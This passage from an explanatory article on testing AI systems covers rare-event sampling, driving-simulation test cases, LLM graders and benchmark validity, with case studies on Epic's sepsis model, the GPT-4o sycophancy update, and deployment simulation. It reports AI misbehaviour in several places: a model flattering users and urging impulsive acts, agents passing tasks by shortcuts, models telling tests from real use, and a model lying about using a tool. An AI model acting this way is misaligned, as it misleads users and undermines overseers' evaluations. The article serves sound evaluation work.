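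If the sampler does pick low sun, but far too rarely, most tests will still miss those failures. Occasionally a test will include one, and its huge weight will make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for language models and warns that the estimate can collapse even as the sampler finds more failures.

Adaptive samplers are especially prone to this because they concentrate on the failures they find first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. An existing method missed the third, which clearly biased its estimate.

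A common safeguard is to mix in ordinary cases. If 10% of the tests come from the usage distribution, no weight can exceed 10, so a single run can't distort the estimate as badly. But this does little to find the missing failures. In 10,000 tests, the 1,000 ordinary ones would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of including even one low-sun failure. Running several searches from very different starting points is more likely to help, as is asking people who know the system what the sampler might have missed.

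### Cases that are too hard or too easy

A search that rewards failures can drift towards cases that no system could pass, and rejecting an autopilot because of them would be a false rejection. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from earlier work. AV-Fuzzer, a tool that steers other simulated vehicles to cause trouble for the car under test, produced 192 accidents. Researchers examined them by hand and attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Another method, which placed vehicles at random and kept them at a constant speed, produced 1,109 accidents, and the other vehicles were responsible for all of them.

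Repetition can also inflate failure counts. In one set of 52 accidents, only 4 were distinct, and the others differed only in objects that should not have affected the car. Zheng and colleagues recommend grouping failures by the conditions that produced them instead of just adding them up.

Easy test cases lead to false acceptance. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. If one is more than 10 metres further from the merge point than the other, they won't collide even if the autopilot ignores the other car. For the same reason, Li and colleagues would rather know how many conflicts a car met and how each ended than how many miles it drove without an incident.

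A useful case lies between these extremes. The system must be able to pass it, and must have to do something in order to pass. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from a junction with a main road, where another car is approaching at the speed limit of 14 metres per second. The first car would reach the junction in 2 seconds at its current speed, or in 1.7 seconds if it accelerated as hard as it could. In those times the other car covers 28 and about 24 metres. Ignoring the length of the cars, the other car's distance from the junction determines what the case tests:

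- **More than 28 metres:** very little, because the first car gets there in time without reacting.
- **Between 24 and 28 metres:** whether it speeds up enough or waits.
- **Less than 24 metres:** whether it waits.

Waiting is possible only if the first car can stop within 20 metres. If it needs 25 metres, every case in the last group is impossible and should not count against the autopilot. A tester therefore has to know how fast the car can brake and accelerate before choosing the cases.

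Huang and colleagues use much the same rule for their agent tests, accepting a task only if a reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, these checks rejected 349 candidates. A separate AI reviewer rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Checking that inaction fails is a good start, but it won't catch every task that is too easy.

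### Two assumptions that most autopilots broke

Testing only the hardest passable cases saves a lot of work if a system that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. If a car can safely pull out with the other car 24 metres away, testers shouldn't need to try it at 26 metres. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if this assumption holds.

Testers often make a second assumption, that a car which completes a manoeuvre safely would also do so when starting from any intermediate state. Li and colleagues call this "determinacy". For example, a car braking from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5. If it stops in time, a separate test that starts from that point on the road at 27.5 metres per second seems unnecessary.

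They tested both assumptions on eight open autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL have separate modules for tasks such as planning and control. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems, in which a learned model handles most of the steps from sensor input to driving decisions. The four scenario types were merging at a give-way sign, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with give-way signs or traffic lights. In each, the car under test had to join or cross the path of another car, with a stationary car further along its own route. The researchers worked out roughly how close the other two cars could be before it was unsafe to go ahead, then varied the two distances around those limits.

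| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Give-way intersection | Traffic lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 0.8% misjudged, 12.7% overcautious | 29.4% misjudged, 3.9% inconsistent | 55.4% misjudged | 27.9% misjudged |
| Autoware | 18.0% misjudged | Stuck (4 of 4) | 61.2% misjudged | 16.7% misjudged |
| Carla | 9.0% misjudged | 17.5% misjudged, stuck (2 of 4) | 47.5% misjudged | Stuck (2 of 4) |
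| LGSVL | 31.5% misjudged | 10.5% misjudged | 58.1% misjudged | Unsafe (4 of 4) |
| InterFuser | 5.1% misjudged, 1.7% inconsistent | 12.5% misjudged, 3.8% inconsistent | 65.5% misjudged | 6.7% misjudged |
| MILE | 9.5% misjudged | Stuck (2 of 2) | 60.3% misjudged | 16.0% misjudged, 7.3% inconsistent |
| Transfuser | 6.8% misjudged, 4.2% inconsistent | Stuck (2 of 2) | 71.5% misjudged | Stuck (2 of 2) |
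| LMDrive | 2.5% misjudged, 4.9% inconsistent | Stuck (2 of 2) | Unsafe (2 of 2) | Unsafe (2 of 2) |

"Misjudged" means that the car went ahead when it should have waited, "inconsistent" that it failed unsafely in an easier case than one it had passed, and "overcautious" that it waited when it could safely have gone. The percentages for these three are shares of test cases. "Stuck" means that the car failed to make progress at every combination of distances, and "unsafe" that it drove unsafely at every combination. The brackets show how many starting states this happened for. For LMDrive, some of these entries don't match the paper's text, which reports, for example, that the car took the wrong route at intersections.

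All eight autopilots are open research systems, so the results don't show how well a commercial robotaxi drives. The percentages aren't the systems' crash rates either, because the tests concentrated on difficult distances. But the results do show that the first assumption can't be taken for granted, since five of the eight autopilots (Apollo and all four end-to-end systems) violated it.

The inconsistent failures are less common than the misjudged ones but harder to find. A tester who knows that a car struggles at 24 metres will run more tests near that distance, but has no reason to test at 40 metres. A search that scores near-misses has the same weakness, because when a failure lies among easy passes, the scores may not show that it is close.

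A change that should make no difference sometimes alters what the car does. In one merge test, LMDrive pulled out safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though merging ahead of the first car would also have put it ahead of the second. Waiting was safe, but the change in behaviour means that a pass in one scene is weak evidence about a scene that differs only in an irrelevant car. In earlier experiments, merely rotating a scene on the map could turn a pass into a failure.

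The second assumption did even worse. All eight autopilots broke it when accelerating, and all but LGSVL broke it when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres.

Such differences can cause a crash. In one test at an intersection with give-way signs, the Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second with another car 27.6 metres from the conflict point, and crossed safely. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres away. In a new test started from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided.

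Li and colleagues conclude that designers should build autopilots to satisfy both assumptions. For braking, they show that calculating each step from the current state by a fixed rule, such as always slowing down at the same rate, is enough. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee the first assumption by design in an end-to-end AI system. Anyone testing such a system should therefore include some cases that look easy, and start some manoeuvres halfway through.

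## Deciding whether an output passes

Li and colleagues could use software to score their driving tests, because a simulator records where every car is and a collision is easy to define. Many outputs are harder to judge. Suppose the ten hospitals also want a language model that turns radiologists' reports into letters patients can understand. Each report could lead to thousands of different good letters, too many to list in advance. Testers call this the oracle problem. They can run the system on as many inputs as they like, but they have no reliable and practical way to tell which outputs are right.

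*Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021), a literature review, divides an oracle into information and a procedure. In a maths test, the information is the answer key and the procedure is how answers are compared with it. Either can be wrong. The key may contain a mistake, or the procedure may reject "1/2" when the key correctly gives "0.5".

### Six ways to judge an output

| Oracle | Example | Cost | Typical error |
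| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact answer | The solution to a maths problem | Low once someone has written the key | Fails a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Rule on the output | The letter must name the same lung as the report | Low | Passes any mistake the rule doesn't cover |
| Measured outcome | A later CT scan shows whether the lung had collapsed | High, and slow | Leaves out patients who never had the scan |
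| Expert judgement | A radiologist reads the letter | High | Depends on which expert reads it |
| Comparison with an older system | Letters that staff wrote last year | Low if the records exist | Treats old mistakes as correct and improvements as failures |
| Grader | Another language model reads the letter | Low | Makes mistakes at a rate nobody may have measured |

Rules work best for narrow properties. Wotawa points out that driving tests can always use the time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash. But a car that never leaves its parking space would pass, so testers need a second rule that requires the car to make progress.

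Even automatic checks that look objective can reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in which language models change real software and automated tests check the new code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct code. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete code passed. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed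 about a third or more of the broken ones.

Measured outcomes are closest to what the hospitals care about, though the tool's own alerts can change those outcomes. Experts can judge sooner, but they don't always agree. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked AI-written software specifications against 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. When there is no complete specification, the Australian government's *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems* recommends comparing the new system with an earlier version or with manual work.

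### Checking how outputs change

Testers can sometimes avoid the oracle problem by checking two outputs against each other. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a program that gives clearly different values for 0.7 and π − 0.7 has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the sine of 0.7. *Machine Learning Testing* uses this equation to explain metamorphic testing, which checks whether an output changes, or stays the same, as it should when the input changes in a known way. The rule connecting the outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

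*Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) describes how researchers used a neural network to redraw driving scenes in different weather, then checked whether a driving system's outputs stayed consistent. If the system steers 2 degrees left on a sunny bend and 15 degrees right on the same bend in rain, a tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without knowing the correct angle.

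To test a chatbot, Wotawa suggests replacing a word in a message with a synonym, or changing the user's race or sex where it shouldn't affect the answer. The hospitals could change "left lung" to "right lung" in a report and check that the letter changes to match.

This method can't detect an error that both outputs share. If the model tells every patient that a collapsed lung will heal without treatment, swapping left and right won't reveal the error. A system that always gives the same output satisfies every relation that requires the output to stay the same, so testers also need relations that require it to change.

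The relation itself can be wrong if it requires the output to stay the same when it should change. A car should brake earlier on a wet road, for instance, and a patient's sex may matter to the medical advice. The changed input may also be faulty, as when redrawing a scene removes a pedestrian.

### What a grader's flags are worth

A grader can judge each output directly at little cost. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists input prices of $0.15 to $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) for the 21 models tested as graders. If each letter and its report came to 1,000 tokens, reading 100,000 pairs would cost $15 to $500. A person who spent two minutes on each pair would need more than 3,300 hours.

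Suppose 100 of the 100,000 letters (0.1%) contain a dangerous mistake. The grader catches 90% of these bad letters and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones, so it flags 90 bad letters and about 500 good ones. It is right about more than 99% of the letters, but only about 15% of its flags are real, and the measured rate of dangerous mistakes is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that also works for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to graders. For failures, it is:

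true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the unrounded measured rate, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.1%, as it should. But the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected rate of bad letters |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 0.32% |
| 0.4% | 0.21% |
| 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 0.6% | −0.01%, which is impossible |

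The catch rate matters much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 0.11%.

Among 1,000 good letters, the grader would wrongly flag about five, though the count could easily be three or seven by chance. To measure this false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 76,000 good letters. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%.

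Having people read the 590 flagged letters takes much less work. They would find about 90 bad ones, and dividing 90 by the catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 100 bad letters in total. The testers then don't need the false-alarm rate, but they still need the catch rate, which is hard to measure when only 10 of the 99,410 unflagged letters are bad. They could plant mistakes in good letters and see how many the grader finds, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

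The correction is more useful when failures are common. Lee and colleagues calculate when correcting a grader gives a more precise estimate than having people judge the same number of outputs themselves, assuming the grader can read an unlimited number. If the grader is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, correcting it gives a more precise estimate when between 17% and 83% of outputs are good. If the grader is right less than about 85% of the time, correcting it never does. By the same calculation, people's labels on the hospitals' letters would give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to estimate the grader's error rates.

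Comparing two models is harder because a grader's error rates may depend on which model wrote the output. Suppose a second model also writes 0.1% bad letters, but in a style that the grader wrongly flags only 0.3% of the time. Its measured rate would be 0.39%, so it would look a third better than the first model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both models' results with the same error rates can reverse their ranking. In a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, the worse model came out ahead with high confidence after the correction.

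### How reliable graders are

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 graders, on three benchmarks with known answers or human preferences. They argue that developers rely too much on raw agreement, because some agreement happens by chance. For example, a grader that passed every one of the hospitals' letters would agree with a perfect expert 99.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

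κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that passes everything. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between pairs of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this drop, since their estimate of chance agreement, about a third, would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest is probably due to ties, which their kappas include but their percentages leave out.

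The study also shows that a consistent grader can be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost the same verdicts when asked again (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1). But when the testers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected of an unbiased grader. Results on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

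Taking a majority vote of grader judgments helps only a little. In *SLR-Eval*, combining nine judgments raised agreement with each of the two human reviewers by about one percentage point. The likely reason is that a grader mostly repeats its mistakes when asked the same question several times, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

### Whether a test measures what it names

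Even with a perfect oracle, a test can measure the wrong property. Many maths exams forbid calculators, so they use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model could answer every question correctly and still struggle with larger numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the property the test is meant to measure.

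Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the property they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

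These figures also rest on expert judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a version of kappa. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it doesn't show whether those are better or worse.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same property rank models similarly. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. The models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.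 A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks' rankings were more alike when both used a grader than when both claimed to measure the same property. This doesn't prove the graders were wrong, since benchmarks with graders also ask for longer, freer answers, but it is a good reason to score some outputs another way.

The choice of oracle can also change what people decide to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), written by a network of government bodies for outside evaluators, warns that automation favours properties that machines can easily score. A program can measure the length of a letter's sentences, but the hospitals need to know whether patients understand when to come back.

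### Auditing an oracle

Before relying on a grader's verdicts, the hospitals can test it much as they would test any other system:

1. Write down what makes a letter bad, and have two radiologists judge the same letters separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before anyone blames the grader.
2. Measure the grader's misses and false alarms separately, on letters from the model under test. In *BenGER* (2026), which used German legal problems, one grader could stand in for an expert on solutions written by people but not on those written by AI, though the study had too few reviewers to be sure.
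3. Try cases with known verdicts, including good letters in an unusual layout and letters with planted mistakes. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, did this with records of AI agents at work, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations.
4. Repeat some judgments, and swap the order if the grader compares two letters. Swapping changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders that Yang and colleagues tested.
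5. Save the grader's full answers, and count those the software can't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software turned unreadable first-round verdicts into votes for answer A and kept no record of how often.
6. Repeat the audit when the grader, its instructions or the model under test changes.

The hospitals should also have people read some of the letters that the grader passed. But as with the X-rays, finding no mistakes in 299 letters would rule out only an error rate of 1% or more. Almost 1,000 of the 99,410 letters could still be bad, so the hospitals still need the planted mistakes.

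## Why systems that pass their tests fail in use

Even with a sound oracle and plenty of trials, good test results may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation gap" and concludes that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or how risky a general-purpose AI system will be. Many tests are out of date or cover only narrow tasks, and some contain questions that the model saw in training.

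Tests often make a system look more useful than it is. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it. Tests can also make a system look less dangerous than it is, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

In each of the following three failures, the developers or researchers had respectable results, and an extra test requiring fairly few resources would have shown the problem. Better test questions would not have prevented all three.

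### A sepsis alert that often came too late

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

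Epic developed and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 843 (12%) of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of those 843 cases, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

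Part of the difference came from the patients. Epic's data came from three other organisations, and the model's accuracy varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, one covering nine hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies' results came from real differences rather than chance.

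Epic had also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh considers this definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he doesn't call Epic's analysis wrong.

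The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 14:00, the patient's score jumps at 14:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:55. A test that counts every score before 14:55 will credit the model with a 40-minute early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected the results. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores counted:

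| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any treatment or test that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so in the bottom row, the model did about as well as flagging patients at random. Some of the drop may be because the model has less data early in a stay. Still, the check needs only stored scores and the times of the doctors' orders. Any hospital could have recorded the model's scores for a few months and run this check before showing staff any alerts.

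Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and that hospitals need to tune the model first. Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Catching them is a benefit if staff still pay attention after dozens of unhelpful alerts. But the threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed.

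Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new model's scores do add to what clinicians already know.

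It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't assume another's threshold will work. The AUCs above also use only the highest score from each patient's visit, but a nurse can't know at the time whether a higher score will follow. When the researchers treated every score as a separate prediction, the AUC for the whole stay fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

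### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with sensitive topics such as suicide. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which the company compares the ratings and behaviour of people who get the new version with those of people who keep the old one.

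OpenAI decided to release the model after the automated tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts had felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", mainly in tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, during hands-on testing.

The update reached all users by 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

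OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its rules for model behaviour discourage it, but no test in the release process measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Even the tests for invented facts and deception were used mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

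The user trial could not make up for the missing test. OpenAI had trained the update with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the result in the A/B test. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in the trial. The trial was also a poor guide to longer use. In the same first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

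Testing the changes one at a time didn't reveal the problem either, because each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Simon Willison (2025), a software blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. OpenAI also says it should have paid more attention to the experts. But a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off to someone would reject many good ones. It would have been better to find out what was bothering the experts and write a test for it.

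Such a test takes little work. OpenAI could have written 200 messages in which users describe a bad plan, such as quitting a job in anger, and sent them to both versions. Suppose the old model endorsed 20 of the plans and the new one 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 15, so the result would have been clear. The company could also have used a metamorphic test, showing the model the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, to see whether the praise changed.

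After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results look good.

### Good medical answers that didn't reach the patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

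The researchers first gave the full scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. They chose the right response from five options 56.3% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the scenarios as if they had the symptoms. Some used one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

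The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In the rest, they often missed it because people had left out important symptoms. Of 30 conversations examined closely, 16 began with an incomplete message. In 7 of those, the person added more symptoms later.

The second loss came when people chose among the model's suggestions. On average a model mentioned 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

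Two common kinds of test would have missed all this. The first was a set of 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. In the second, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models, including another copy of itself. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose, and only weakly predicted where people would choose the wrong response.

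A trial with real people need not be expensive. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost much more. Even 30 participants could show a developer that people using the model do much worse than the model alone. If 10 of them named a relevant condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 53%, far below the model's own 94.9%. Testing whether the model beats a search engine would take more people, about 190 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 47%.

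The study has limits. The participants were not ill, so they didn't feel the worry that might change how carefully a patient describes symptoms. The experiment was run in 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether people using them will also do better. Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The ten hospitals can't assume that a good X-ray tool will make their radiologists better.

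### Five causes and how to tell them apart

These cases involve five causes, and most systems that disappoint in use suffer from more than one.

| Cause | Example | Affordable check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different inputs | Michigan's patients were not like those at Epic's test sites | Run the system on a sample of the buyer's own cases |
| Untested property | No release test measured GPT-4o's flattery | Ask early testers what bothers them, and write a test for it |
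| Proxy measure | Billing codes stood in for sepsis, and thumbs-up ratings for good advice | Compare the proxy with the real outcome in a few hundred cases |
| People's reactions | People left out symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions | Watch 30 intended users try the system |
| Change over time | Flattery that pleases in one conversation may do harm over months | Follow the same users for several weeks |

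Collecting more test cases of the same kind fixes none of these problems. If Epic had tested its first model on ten times as many stays with the same billing codes, it would have measured more precisely how well the model predicted those codes, which was the wrong thing to measure.

People's opinion of a system is also a proxy. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Many other studies have found real gains, but this result is a reason to time the work instead of asking people whether they got faster.

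People's reactions to a system can distort the measurement of its accuracy. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. To check for this, Wong, Currey and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the switch. They found no change, which makes a large distortion less likely.

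Suppose the X-ray tool missed 0.5% of collapsed lungs in testing, but the hospitals find that far more patients than expected wait too long for treatment. The team could look for the cause in this order:

1. Run the original test images again. If the results are worse than before, the software has changed.
2. Have radiologists label recent images, and measure the tool's miss rate on those. If it is much higher than 0.5%, the inputs differ from the test images, or have changed since.
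3. If the tool did flag the delayed patients, check when each flag appeared. A flag that arrives after 40 minutes points to an untested property, since the team measured accuracy but not speed.
4. If the flags were prompt, watch what staff do with them. They may have started to ignore flags after too many false ones.

If staff also act promptly, the remaining possible cause is the proxy. The hospitals wanted faster treatment, but the team measured how many collapsed lungs the tool flagged. Patients may be waiting because no surgeon is free to treat them, and changing the tool would not fix that.

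### Tests that did predict use

The gap does not always appear. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the second version of its sepsis model, and an outside study found 0.82 to 0.92 at four others. All four had tuned the model on their own patients beforehand, so a hospital that skips this step may not see similar results. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

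Another of Epic's models predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site. The review that combined the sepsis studies also combined five outside studies of this model, with 145,595 patients, and found an AUC of 0.70. Three of the five studies had a significant risk of bias, but the drop is much smaller than for the first sepsis model, probably because the outcome is easier to define. Hospitals record whether and when a patient returns, so the developer and the hospital are less likely to measure different things.

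These successes concern the accuracy of predictions, which is only part of being fit for use. The study of the second sepsis model was not designed to show whether fewer patients died. Field-testing can measure such effects because it examines a system where it is used, and Bengio and colleagues list it as a complement to testing the model alone. Language models are also hard to test because people ask them about almost anything, but developers can get closer to real use by having a new model respond to recent conversations before they release it.

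## Testing a model on a replay of real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well a replay of recent ChatGPT conversations predicts how often a new model will misbehave. They call this method deployment simulation.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and pick users' messages from them at random.
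2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Have an automated auditor search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any important ones to the list.
5. Freeze the measurements by fixing the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
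6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose someone asked the current model to help plan a birthday party, and then asked what a cake for 30 people would cost. The new model gets the whole exchange, including the question about the cake, but not the current model's answer to that question. If the new model makes up a price and tells the user it looked the price up, the grader should flag the answer for lying about tools. If the grader flags 60 of 200,000 answers for this, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.

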